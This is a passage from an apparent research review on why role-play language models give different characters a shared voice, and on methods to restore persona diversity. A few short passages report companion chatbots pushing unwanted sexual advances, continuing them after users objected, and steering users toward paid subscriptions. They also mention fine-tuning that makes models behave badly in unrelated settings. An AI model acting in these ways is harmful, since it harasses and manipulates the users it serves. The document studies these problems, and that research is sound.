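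The answers aren't entirely random, since fidelity is 0.41, but the signal could be weak. Each trait score averages about nine questions. If single answers varied as much as random ones, with a standard deviation of 1.41, the average of nine would have a standard deviation of about 0.47. A *d* of 1.1 would then put high and low characters only half a point apart on the five-point scale. The scoring might also add noise. When a model wrote out its reasoning, Xiao and colleagues had another model extract the rating, which would be hard to do from a reply such as a stage direction about seedlings.

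CoSER-Llama-8B raises the same suspicion on the moral task. It stayed near the midpoint on personality, but on the dilemmas it had the widest answer range of any model, 4.27, and the highest complexity, 45.3. Xiao and colleagues take this as evidence that collapse depends on the task. They have no human answers to these dilemmas, though, so it is unclear whether a range of 4.27 is lifelike or excessive.

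The share of variation in these answers that politics explains is also close to what chance would produce. With four political types among 1,144 characters, politics would appear to explain about 0.26% of the variation (3/1,143) even if it had no effect. The reported figure is 0.3% for CoSER-Llama-8B and at most 0.5% for any model. The prompt's instruction to judge as an impartial observer may be the reason. Either way, a wide range of moral answers is weak evidence of a varied cast if the answers are unrelated to the characters' politics.

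### Asking the same character twice

Repeating the questions would separate differences between characters from noise. If the sailor consistently answers 2 and the nurse consistently answers 4, they differ. If both give a different number on each attempt, the cast looks just as varied in a single round, but that variety doesn't reflect differences between the characters.

Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, provide measures for this. They had models play 100 personas and answer 30 questions about moral values on a scale from 0 to 5, ten times each. Let *μ_pq* be persona *p*'s average answer to question *q*, and *σ_pq* the standard deviation of its repeated answers. With *P* personas and *Q* questions,

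$$S = \frac{1}{Q}\sum_q \sqrt{\frac{1}{P}\sum_p (\mu_{pq} - \bar{\mu}_q)^2}, \qquad R = \frac{1}{\bar{\sigma}}$$

*μ̄_q* is the average over all personas, and *σ̄* is the average of all *σ_pq*. Susceptibility *S* measures how much the personas differ, and robustness *R* measures how consistently each persona repeats itself.

Across 15 general-purpose models, susceptibility varied little, from about 0.66 to 1.04, while robustness ranged from about 3.3 for two Grok models and DeepSeek V3 to 108 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The two measures were essentially uncorrelated. Robustness depended almost entirely on which company made the model. Costa and colleagues take this as a sign that post-training sets robustness, and they suggest that pretraining mostly determines susceptibility.

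Later results complicate that suggestion. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) fine-tuned four models on insecure code, a kind of narrow training that makes models behave badly in unrelated situations. Susceptibility rose by 70% on average, so later training can clearly change it. But the personas were further apart because their answers had become all-or-nothing, not because the personas had become richer. In GPT-4o, the share of answers at the two ends of the scale rose from 19% to 73%, and average robustness across the four models fell by 75%. This pattern closely resembles the exaggerated extraverts and introverts in Xiao and colleagues' study.

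Even training on secure code, the harmless control, reduced robustness by 60% on average. Many kinds of fine-tuning might therefore make a role-played character's answers less repeatable, and researchers who ask each question only once could mistake this inconsistency for variety.

Neither paper tests a role-play fine-tune, but the same method would settle the doubts about M2-her and CoSER-Llama-8B. If M2-her answers at random, its repeated answers on the five-point scale will have a standard deviation near 1.41, which gives a robustness of about 0.7. Averages of ten random answers would still differ between characters by about 0.45, and researchers would have to subtract this noise before interpreting susceptibility. They should also keep the sampling settings that Xiao and colleagues used. Costa and colleagues sampled at a low temperature, which makes a model repeat the same answer even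 when it gives several answers similar probabilities. With 100 of the characters, the personality test would take 44,000 one-digit answers per model, as many as Costa and Vicente collected from each version of GPT-4o.

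## The recurring voice of role-play models

Someone who talks to several characters on one app may notice that the sailor and the nurse sigh in the same way and fall in love equally fast. The traits that recur regardless of the character card make up the model's house persona. They can involve wording, layout, plot or temperament, and fixing one of these may not change the others.

### Four kinds of habit

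Stock phrases and names are the easiest habits to spot. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) had four general-purpose models each write 5,000 stories from prompts such as "Write a story." Of these stories, 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words, including "Elias", "Mara" and "keeper", and half featured a lighthouse. A character card already supplies the main character's name, so role-players are more likely to see the name Elias given to a side character, such as an innkeeper or a stranger at the door.

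Layout habits concern the order of a reply's parts. In an extreme case, HER's collapsed training run, nearly every reply arranged thought, action and speech in the same way. CoSER-Llama-8B also showed a layout habit, using the same opening template for a fifth of its self-introductions.

The plot habit users mention most is a drift toward romance. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), an interview study of AI companions, one woman complained that hers "turns every topic into something sexual". *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025) reports similar complaints from reviewers of the companion app Replika, including one who described advances that continued after the reviewer mentioned being in a relationship.

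A shared temperament is harder to detect, because in any single chat it could belong to the character. Shi and colleagues give the example of Henry Long, a practical man who by the tenth round of a simulation is talking about a room's "calibrated rhythm". Yi and colleagues found that models play heroic and neutral traits well but lose the most marks on traits typical of villains. A villain and a hero may therefore end up more alike in temperament than their character cards specify.

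### Counting overused phrases

Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, measure stock wording by comparing a model's text with human writing. For a word or phrase *p*, they compute

$$\rho(p) = \frac{f_{\text{model}}(p)}{f_{\text{human}}(p)}$$

where *f* is how often *p* occurs relative to the length of the text. They collected 2,000 pieces of fiction from Gemma 3 12B and compared them with general word statistics, Reddit stories and out-of-copyright books. The name Elara had a ratio of 85,513. After they removed common small words, "heart hammered ribs" had a ratio of 1,192 and "voice trembling slightly" 731.

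A word can have a huge ratio without readers seeing it constantly. If people use a name once in 100 million words and a model uses it once in 1,200, the ratio is about 83,000. A more ordinary phrase can have a far lower ratio and annoy readers more.

To compare models, Paech and colleagues gave each one a "slop fingerprint", which lists the 120 words, 40 two-word phrases and 40 three-word phrases it overuses most. Each entry must appear in responses to at least three prompts. The distance between two models is the average difference in rank between their lists. Models from the same family had similar fingerprints, but some habits were widespread. Among 67 models, "flickered" was on 98.5% of the lists and "voice barely whisper" was on 68.7%.

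These figures describe a model's prose as a whole, which is not quite the same as a house persona. The ratio would be the same whether a hundred mentions of a barely audible voice described one shy character or a hundred different ones. To identify a house persona, researchers would also need to count how many character cards produce the phrase and compare that with how often human writers reuse it across their own characters.

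Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, use a measure that needs no human baseline. If name *i* occurs *cᵢ* times among *N* named characters, the chance that two randomly chosen characters share a name is

$$SR = \frac{\sum_i c_i(c_i - 1)}{N(N - 1)}$$

The average across their models was 7.3%. Like the effective answer range, this can be expressed as a number of equally popular options, here about 14 names.

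Fixed lists of clichés are less reliable. *SlopBench* (Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh, 2026) tested 18 models on emails, essays, social posts and workplace chat. The typical model used "delve" and "tapestry" no more than people did, and every model had a more varied vocabulary than the human texts. The researchers randomly changed the weights of their four measures 500 times, and the full ranking of the models changed every time.

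Measurements of this kind on role-play fine-tunes are scarce. Mozo Quesada and colleagues tested 20 general-purpose models and variants, and the main Antislop experiments also used general-purpose models. The cliché count for the community model StyleTune is one of the few exceptions, but it doesn't compare characters.

### The complaints about PipSqueak 2

Most evidence about the voices of commercial role-play models therefore comes from users. Character.AI promised stronger character consistency and better memory when it made PipSqueak 2 the default for free accounts in April 2026. One Reddit post criticising the model received more than a thousand upvotes, according to PiunikaWeb. 404 Media's *'Lobotomized'* describes a feedback thread, started by the company's own employees, with 1,000 comments, almost all of them negative. In the top comment, a user called the model "way over dramatic".

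The complaints cover three of the four kinds of habit:

- Wording: replies paraphrased what the user had just written, and asking for another version produced nearly the same text.
- Layout: characters narrated at length and delivered internal monologues but hardly spoke.
- Plot: characters became affectionate where the story didn't call for it.

Not all of these are signs of a house persona. Two nearly identical versions of the sailor's reply show that he has become predictable, possibly as a side effect of the promised consistency, but not that he sounds like the nurse. Romance that intrudes on unrelated plots is better evidence, provided it happens with many kinds of characters.

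PipSqueak 2 Yap, the experimental variant, had more dialogue and less narration. PiunikaWeb reports that users found its characters more engaging and its language less flowery. Some still found it repetitive, and complaints about forced romance and dashes continued. If these impressions are accurate, the company changed the mix of dialogue and narration without changing the model's tendency to force romance into the plot, so the two are at least partly separable.

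User reports can't establish how common any of this is. People who are content with a model have little reason to post, and upvotes measure agreement, not how many chats were affected. Some of the anger may also have been about the advertisements, filters and loss of models in the same weeks rather than PipSqueak 2's prose.

Romance is especially hard to judge from complaints because many users want it. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Qin and colleagues, 2026) found that Character.AI users seek intimate role-play in well-defined scenarios, often with a young, masculine character who has power over them. If a card describes a brooding mafia boss, his advances may be good role-play. In *Technically Love* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about romance with AI, many people reported unwanted sexual advances, while others complained that an update had stopped them from having any romance.

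A controlled test would have been simple while the old styles were still available. Someone could have played the same unromantic scenes, such as buying bread or repairing a boat, with the same cards in Soft Launch and PipSqueak 2, and counted how many became romantic with each.

### Where the voice comes from

The simplest explanation is that assistant habits survive role-play training. Most of these models started as assistants, and an assistant's reluctance to be cruel would explain the weak villains. Hamilton and Mimno suggest something similar for the lighthouse stories. The stories used to post-train the open model OLMo 3 include plenty of fan fiction and adult content, but the finished model writes about gentle tradespeople, perhaps because its training favoured the safest examples. However, this explanation doesn't account well for unsolicited sexual advances, which assistant tuning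 normally discourages.

The voice may also come from the teacher model. Many role-play models learn from text that Claude or GPT-4o wrote, and style seems to pass easily from teacher to student. But imitation alone doesn't explain how strong some habits are. Elias appears about 53 times per million words in OLMo 3's post-training stories, but 2,428 times per million, or 46 times as often, in the stories that the four models generated.

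Preference training could supply the missing amplification. When the penalty for moving away from the starting model is weak, a small advantage in reward can multiply the odds of a reply dozens of times over. The 11 words are also more common in the stories from OLMo 3's later training stages:

| OLMo 3 training stage | Stories | Share containing one of the 11 words |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 68,674 | 3.0% |
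| DPO | 6,876 | 8.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3,408 | 10.9% |

This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. More than two thirds of the stories with these words were in the SFT data, and Hamilton and Mimno did not retrain the model without those stories. The factor of 46 probably also exaggerates the amplification, because many of the training stories are about particular characters or shows, whereas "Write a story" doesn't specify a subject. A model could learn from a few examples to include a lighthouse when the request is open, with no reward involved.

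On companion platforms, the preferences come from users, so the most natural explanation for the romance is that training pulls characters toward a new average based on those preferences. MiniMax saw regenerations cluster in love scenes. A reward model trained mostly on such scenes could learn to score affection highly, even for characters in adventure stories. This explanation is consistent with many people hating the result, because a role-play model can score well on average and still displease a large minority.

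Other causes are possible. In the Replika study, 93 users (11.6%) complained that the chatbot began a romantic or sexual conversation and then prompted them to buy a subscription to continue. That looks more like a sales strategy than a result of averaging people's preferences. Novels and role-play forums also contain a lot of romance, so a model could learn to start romantic conversations from human writing.

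The explanations can also work together, because preference training can raise the probability of things a model already writes. A model might learn "voice barely above a whisper" from a teacher model, and training on users' reactions might then make it use the phrase constantly. To separate the causes, researchers would have to change one part of the training at a time and test every version on the same character cards.

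| Explanation | What to change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant habits | Start from the base model instead of the assistant | The habit weakens or disappears |
| Teacher's voice | Have a different model, or people, write the training replies | The habits shift toward those of the new writer |
| Users' preferences | Use feedback from adventure players instead of romance players | The habit appears only after preference training and differs between the groups |

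The second test is whether the student resembles its teacher more than it resembles unrelated models. Almost every model overuses "flickered", so finding it in both Claude and a Claude-trained model proves very little.

### Blocking words and phrases

Many remedies change how software picks each token without changing the model's weights. DRY (Don't Repeat Yourself), by Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, lowers the probability of tokens that would continue a sequence already present in the conversation. This reliably stops loops. But if the sailor and the nurse each say "a breath she didn't know she was holding" once, in separate chats, DRY doesn't detect the repetition. It can also suppress a character's intended catchphrase.

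When several tokens exceed a probability threshold, Weidmann's XTC (Exclude Top Choices) sometimes removes all of them except the least likely. Suppose the threshold is 10% and the options for a name are Elara at 50%, Mara at 20%, Nadia at 12% and others below 10%. XTC removes Elara and Mara, and Nadia's share rises to 40%. But if "whisper" has a 95% chance of following "voice barely above a", no other token reaches the threshold, so XTC doesn't remove it.

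XTC also doesn't distinguish a cliché from a character trait. If the sailor would answer "Aye" 70% of the time and "Yes" 15%, XTC removes "Aye" and makes him talk more like everyone else. As Paech and colleagues point out, a model's most likely tokens aren't necessarily the ones it overuses.

Their own sampler works from a list of overused phrases:

1. The model writes normally while the software watches for a listed phrase.
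2. When a whole phrase appears, the software goes back to its first token and multiplies that token's probability by 10⁻¹⁰ˢ, where *s* is a strength between 0 and 1.
3. It draws again, considering only tokens that are reasonably likely compared with the best remaining one.
4. If the same token comes up again, the phrase stays.

The last step lets a model use a banned word when the context requires it. In an essay about tapestries, "tapestry" might have a probability of 0.99 and the next most likely word 0.0005. At *s* = 0.2, the probability of "tapestry" falls to 0.0099. The other word is still only about 5% as likely, below the 10% cutoff, so "tapestry" remains.

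On Gemma 3 12B, the sampler removed every banned pattern, even with a list of 8,000, without lowering the quality scores GPT-5 gave the writing. But it cut generation speed by 69% with 1,000 patterns and 96% with 8,000.

Paech and colleagues therefore also trained the model to avoid the banned phrases. Their method, final token preference optimisation (FTPO), applies only at the token where a banned phrase would begin. After "Once upon a time, Princess", it makes "Elara" less likely and several alternatives, such as "Nadia" and "Freya", more likely. It stops raising an alternative once that token leads by a set margin, and it keeps predictions for the rest of the vocabulary close to the original model's.

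| Gemma 3 12B | Banned patterns removed | Writing quality | Vocabulary diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0% | 67.8 | 100 |
| FTPO, 2,000 patterns | 92% | 68.9 | 101 |
| FTPO, 8,000 patterns | 83% | 67.5 | 95 |
| DPO, 2,000 patterns | 82% | 63.0 | 91 |
| DPO, 8,000 patterns | 81% | 54.6 | 74 |

FTPO is the better way to remove known phrases, but new habits can replace them. When Mozo Quesada and colleagues told models to avoid their own 20 favourite names, Gemma began calling characters Hemlock. The chance of a match on an old favourite fell from 7.0% to 0.2%, while matches on other names rose to 1.4%. They call this a balloon effect, since squeezing one part makes another swell. The overall chance of a match still fell by more than three quarters. The names also became odder, with the share of real English first names falling from 52% to 20%.

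Their own method tracks how often names have been used. The model writes a story with placeholders and proposes five sets of names, and the software favours sets with names that have rarely appeared. In its strictest form, this reduced the chance of a match to 0.4%. But at one setting where they compared whole stories, the stories stayed much the same apart from the names, with average similarity falling by only 0.013 on a scale where 1 means identical.

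All these methods mainly vary the wording. They apply the same rule to every character card, so if a ban stops a nurse and a sailor from whispering, both may start to murmur instead.

### Selecting lines for a whole cast

*TalkMatrix* (Tsutsumi and Jinnai, 2026) compares characters directly. It arranges dialogue in a grid, with a row for each character and a column for each situation. A model writes 16 candidate lines for every cell, and the software selects one per cell so that the whole grid meets four requirements: lines should match their character, match their situation, differ between characters in the same situation, and vary between situations for the same character.

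Let *x_ij* be the line for character *i* in situation *j*, and let *d* be the distance between two lines in content and style. With *m* characters, the score for differences between characters is

$$C_D = \min_j \frac{1}{\binom{m}{2}} \sum_{i<h} d(x_{ij}, x_{hj})$$

The minimum comes from the situation where the characters sound most alike, so variety in one situation can't make up for uniformity in another. The total score depends on the weakest of the four requirements, with a small bonus for lines that are typical of their cell's candidates. The software starts from a random selection, then goes through the cells one by one and switches each to the candidate that most improves the total. It does this from 30 starting points and keeps the best grid.

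Tsutsumi and Jinnai tested the method on 25 Japanese board-game scenarios, each with six characters and six situations, such as the start of a game or a defeat. A judge model scored the six-by-six grids from 0 to 10.

| How the lines were selected | Score |
|---|---|
| At random | 5.46 |
| Separately, by closeness to the character | 5.48 |
| Whole grid, ignoring differences between characters | 5.36 |
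| Whole grid, all four requirements | 6.44 |

Picking the most in-character line for each character separately brought almost no gain. The improvement also disappeared when the software ignored differences between characters. The share of distinct words rose only from 0.625 to 0.637, so the judge was apparently responding to more than new wording. TalkMatrix thus comes closer than the phrase bans to varying the characters themselves.

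The evidence is still limited, because the judge was instructed to assess nearly the same four qualities that the software was optimising, and no people rated the dialogue. The method suits games with scripted situations better than open conversation. Filling the grid one situation at a time scored almost as well (6.32), so a platform might be able to compare a new reply with what other characters have said in similar scenes. But TalkMatrix can only select lines the model has already written, so if all 16 of the sailor's candidates are warm, he will be warm too.

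## Approaches that keep or return to the base model

The most direct test of whether role-play training restores persona range would compare three related models playing the same characters: a base model, the assistant made from it, and a role-play model made from either. Role-play training would have restored the range if the role-play model's characters differed from one another about as much as the base model's did, and more than the assistant's. Each character would need to answer several times so that researchers could distinguish differences between characters from random variation in their answers.

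Nobody seems to have published this comparison. Xiao and colleagues' study of 1,144 characters did not include base models. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) come closest in *Flipping the Dialogue*, but they cover only one kind of role, a person using a chatbot. They trained the base version of Llama 3 8B on the human side of 343,951 conversations with ChatGPT, using a one-sentence summary of what the user wanted instead of a character card.

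| | Base | Instruct | UserLM-8b (trained from base) | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on real users' messages | 48.1 | 21.4 | 4.3 | – |
| Variety of words across opening messages | – | 81% | 95% | 94% |
| Detector's confidence that a person wrote the text | – | 0.2% | 80% | 90% |
| Stays in the user's role | – | 63% | 94% | – |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. A value of 4 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. The other tests did not include the base model, so the three-way comparison covers only the first row.

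UserLM-8b is still informative, because none of the role-play projects described earlier trained a base model on human-written dialogue alone. People wrote every message it was trained to produce, and GPT-4o wrote only the summaries. The trained model's opening messages were as varied as real ones, at least in wording.

The base model scored poorly in Naous and colleagues' test, but on messages from the same collection, Kang and colleagues measured a perplexity of 4.3 for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and 5.3 for its Instruct version. Kang and colleagues tested later messages, which follow several turns of conversation, while Naous and colleagues also included opening messages. The studies also used different Llama releases. Still, a gap this large between the studies suggests that a base model's performance depends heavily on what it reads first.

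### Writing a document instead of a card

A base model treats the instructions in a character card as text to continue. It might continue "You are a gruff sailor" with a second card, or with a forum post asking for feedback on the first.

In *Spotting Out-of-Character Behavior*, Shin, Oh and colleagues (2025) told base and instruction-tuned models to be high, neutral or low on one personality trait, then had GPT-4o score each sentence of the resulting interviews, essays and social media posts. For the base version of Llama 3 8B, 41% of the scorable sentences matched the assigned level, compared with 65% for the Instruct version. A model that ignored the instruction would average 33%, since each of the three levels was the target equally often. In the interviews, 39% of the base model's sentences revealed too little about personality to score, compared with 5% of the Instruct model's. The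 base model also varied more from one attempt to the next.

To get a character from a base model, people therefore write the start of a document in which that character would naturally speak next. The table shows one way to set up the sailor for each kind of model.

| | Assistant or role-play model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| Who he is | A card: Tom, 61, retired trawler skipper, gruff, misses the sea | The opening of a local newspaper interview, in which the reporter finds Tom on the quay, mending a net he no longer needs |
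| How he talks | "Uses short sentences" | Two earlier answers, both short and grudging |
| The user's question | A message asking whether he misses the work | The same question, printed as the reporter's next one |
| End of the prompt | A request to reply as Tom | Tom's name and a colon |
| End of the reply | The model signals that it has finished | The software cuts the text where the reporter speaks again |

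Everything in the interview, including the type of document it appears in, is evidence about who is speaking. Newspapers tidy up quotes, so a court transcript might produce a Tom with rougher speech. The method takes more skill than filling in a character card, and a careless sentence in the opening can change the character.

Even a good opening leaves room for many versions of Tom. If the software runs the same prompt twice, he may mention a wife in one run and say he never married in the other. Kang and colleagues argue that this isn't an error, because both versions fit the description. To keep the same Tom, the software has to add each new fact to the prompt or begin with a backstory long enough to rule out most alternatives.

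Giving a model a list of facts about a person in interview form does little by itself to help it predict that person's responses. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) assembled transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and tested how well models predicted each person's responses. They then put a short interview before each transcript, giving the participant's age, nationality, education and similar details where available. This changed the predictions by at most 0.02 standard deviations in either direction, for base and tuned models alike. Many of the tasks, such as deciding whether "bunkpunk" is an English word, may have little to do with nationality, but the result was the same in experiments on development, where age matters. For role-play, a sample of how a character talks is probably more useful than biographical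 details such as a date of birth.

### Persona mixtures and tandem models

Kang and colleagues use the name "persona mixture model" for a model that keeps a broad, realistic distribution over possible speakers. Pretrained base models are the current examples. Their tandem model tries to fix a base model's lapses without retraining it, by pairing it with an assistant-tuned model:

1. The base model reads an ordinary transcript that ends with the speaker's name, and writes several candidate replies.
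2. The tuned model compares the candidates with the conversation. In one version, it first writes a plan of what the speaker believes, wants and intends. In another, it takes the first candidate that passes every item on a checklist.
3. The tuned model returns its choice word for word. It may not edit the reply, so its own phrasing can't get in.

This is close to the best-of-N sampling that Chai used, except that the selector looks for a plausible reply and not an engaging one.

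The researchers tested the approach on five English collections: Reddit threads, two sets of chatbot conversations, and two sets of dialogues about bookings or travel. At each point in a conversation, they drew eight replies and measured their variety with the Vendi score. Let *λᵣ* be the eigenvalues of a table of similarities between the replies, scaled to add up to one. Then

$$V = \exp\left(-\sum_r \lambda_r \log \lambda_r\right)$$

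Eight identical replies score 1, and eight entirely unrelated ones score 8. The table gives results for Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model, with a tuned Qwen3-14B as the selector in the tandem. Closeness to human text is the 0-to-1 score described earlier.

| | Variety: base | Variety: tuned | Variety: tandem | Closeness: base | Closeness: tuned | Closeness: tandem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
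| Reddit | 6.2 | 5.1 | 5.4 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| WildChat (chatbot) | 6.0 | 5.5 | 5.1 | 0.97 | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| LMSYS (chatbot) | 6.2 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| MultiWOZ (bookings) | 5.1 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| DialOp (travel) | 6.4 | 4.8 | 5.8 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.57 |

The base model alone was more varied than the tandem model on every collection, and the tandem was no more varied than the tuned Mistral model on the chatbot conversations. These numbers don't support the diversity part of the abstract's claim that tandem models have the best overall accuracy and diversity. Choosing the most plausible of several candidates narrows the output, as best-of-N sampling generally does.

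The tandem did better at ordering conversational moves, such as asking, informing and thanking. For sequences of three moves in the booking dialogues, its distance from the human pattern was 0.28, compared with 0.33 for the base Mistral model and 0.35 for the tuned one. This gain is useful for a character who has to pursue a purpose over a long scene.

The variety evidently comes from the base model. On Reddit, variety was 5.6 when Qwen's base version supplied the candidates, but 3.1 when the tuned Qwen3-14B both supplied and chose them. The pairing also matters. On the booking dialogues, Qwen's base version scored 0.71 for closeness to human text by itself, but only 0.40 in the tandem.

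These experiments included no role-play fine-tunes or character cards for fictional people. The speakers were real, and the prompt usually contained samples of their talk. Variety here also means the spread of replies at one point in one conversation, not differences between characters. Once Tom's character is settled, a wide spread could make him seem erratic.

Tandem models also don't yet solve the problem of playing people who know less than the model does. Kang and colleagues are exploring a supervisor that would estimate how likely the character is to know a fact, and have the base model regenerate its text without that fact when the character shouldn't know it. The supervisor would also have to filter out harmful text, which base models can produce.

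### Story models and fine-tunes from base checkpoints

Some commercial story-writing models stay closer to pretraining. NovelAI built its own 13-billion-parameter model, Kayra, and trained it on about 1.6 trillion tokens of text. It later fine-tuned a version of Llama 3 on its collection of stories. Writers can start a story and let the model continue it.

With Xialong, a newer model, NovelAI tried to restore the range of a base model by fine-tuning Zhipu's GLM-4.6, which had already been through reinforcement learning. NovelAI says that Xialong, unlike GLM-4.6, doesn't have a "collapsed token probability space", so retrying a passage can produce a different continuation. The company also used its own reinforcement learning to discourage repetition. It gives no measurements to support its claim, but anyone with access to both models could test it by generating sixteen continuations of the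 same opening with each and comparing the Vendi scores.

There is some independent evidence that base models vary their style more than instruction-tuned ones. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), a base version of Llama 3.1 performed best overall. An instruction-tuned model failed badly on some texts, which all landed at nearly the same point on the scales of style.

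The best starting point for a fine-tune seems to depend on its data, and human-written targets seem to favour the base model. Naous and colleagues also trained their user model from the Instruct version of Llama 3 8B. Its perplexity on a separate set of conversations was 27.3, while the model trained from the base version scored 14.9 without a summary of the user's aim and 7.4 with one. In the OpenCharacter experiments, where assistants had written the training replies, the Instruct checkpoint did better.

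*AdaMARP* (2026) illustrates a drawback of starting from a base checkpoint. Its training data combine scenes from books with synthetic ones. On CharacterBench, a test of single replies, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained on this data scored 3.68, the best result among the Qwen models. A base Llama 3.1 8B trained on the same data scored 3.52, just below the 3.53 of a Llama trained on CoSER's data. The recommended remedy is to mix in general instruction data, as CoSER did. This helps the model follow instructions but also brings back the assistant's way of writing, which starting from a base model was meant to avoid.

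UserLM-8b also had trouble following a brief. In simulated coding and maths tasks, it made demands that weren't in the brief at a rate of 44%, compared with 1% for GPT-4o, and the researchers added guardrails to control its noisier output. Inventing requirements is realistic for a user, but a creator who has written a detailed past for Tom may not want the model to invent a different one.

### Where post-training loses diversity

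If assistant tuning permanently destroyed variety, only a return to the base model would help. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) traced the loss through 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose makers publish the weights after each stage of training. The researchers sampled 16 answers to every prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning.

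Olmo's Think line learned from reasoning written by two teacher models. The Instruct line started from Think's SFT checkpoint and used data from a wider range of sources. RL-Zero skipped SFT and DPO and applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model. The changes below are percentages of the base model's diversity.

| | After SFT | Change from DPO | Change from reinforcement learning | Finally retained |
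|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The Instruct row is the most relevant to role-play. This model line started from a checkpoint that had lost 62% of the base model's diversity, and its own SFT reduced the loss to 38%. Across tasks, SFT restored a median of 40% of the lost diversity. Further training can therefore restore some of the diversity that earlier training removed. DPO then removed almost as much as SFT had restored.

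Role-play SFT might have a similar effect, particularly if many people wrote the dialogue. Replies from a single teacher model are less promising, and preference training on users' reactions could narrow the range again. This is an extrapolation, since the study included no role-play models. Karouzos and colleagues also point out that some of the recovery may come from retraining a collapsed model, whatever the data.

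In creative writing, the base model's 16 stories for a prompt were more varied than the finished models' stories, with a Vendi score of 6.9 compared with about 2.6. Yet a judge model preferred the finished models' stories more than 97% of the time. RL-Zero kept nearly all of the variety, but its stories were no better than the base model's. The Think model used a richer mix of words than the base model but told more similar stories, so word counts would not have shown the narrowing, just as they did not in HER's collapsed run.

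Some of a base model's variety consists of mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues measured how much of the decline in variety after tuning remained when they counted only correct answers. On one coding test, less than 10% of the decline remained, so tuning had mostly removed errors. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% remained. Role-play has no answer key, but a character who breaks off to list the ingredients of a soup makes the output more varied without showing a wider range. Trainers therefore don't need to restore all of a base model's diversity.

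### Whether better prompting is enough

A more optimistic view is that the range is still in a tuned model's weights and users only need a better way to reach it. Lu and colleagues' work on the Assistant Axis supports this, since a small push on the activations made models take on other roles more fully. So does Dierking and colleagues' finding that models recovered steerability after recognition training, which didn't teach them to voice the missing viewpoints.

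Attempts to restore persona range through prompts alone have had less success. Naous and colleagues told assistant models to be brief, reveal information gradually and make occasional typos, but a detector still put the chance that a person had written their messages at 3% or less. Karouzos and colleagues suppressed the Think models' written reasoning to test whether that format was limiting variety. Diversity rose slightly in stories but otherwise barely changed.

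Raising the sampling temperature, which makes less likely tokens more common, probably isn't a complete fix either. Binz and colleagues found that models' single best guess about a person's response was right less often after post-training. Training had therefore changed which response the models ranked most likely, which overconfidence alone would not do.

But the same study gives the optimists some support. When base and tuned models predicted responses in the experiment transcripts, instruction tuning worsened the fit by an average of only 0.11 standard deviations. Choices in an experiment are much simpler than dialogue, but a detailed record of what someone has done may keep a tuned model closer to that person than an instruction to imitate them would. Sorensen and colleagues found less encouraging results. Tuned models often did worse than base models even when the prompt included examples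 of a person's answers.

Further training can also improve on the base model, depending on whose behaviour the model is trained on. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on people's choices in earlier experiments, predicted behaviour in new tasks better than its base model by 0.28 standard deviations.

A developer who can retrain a model or adjust its activations may find it easy to recover range that remains in the weights, but a user of a companion app can only write a card. Researchers could easily test how much of the gap comes from the card itself by giving the tuned version of an open-weight model Tom's newspaper interview as plain text, exactly as the base model receives it, and comparing the answers with those it gives from the card.
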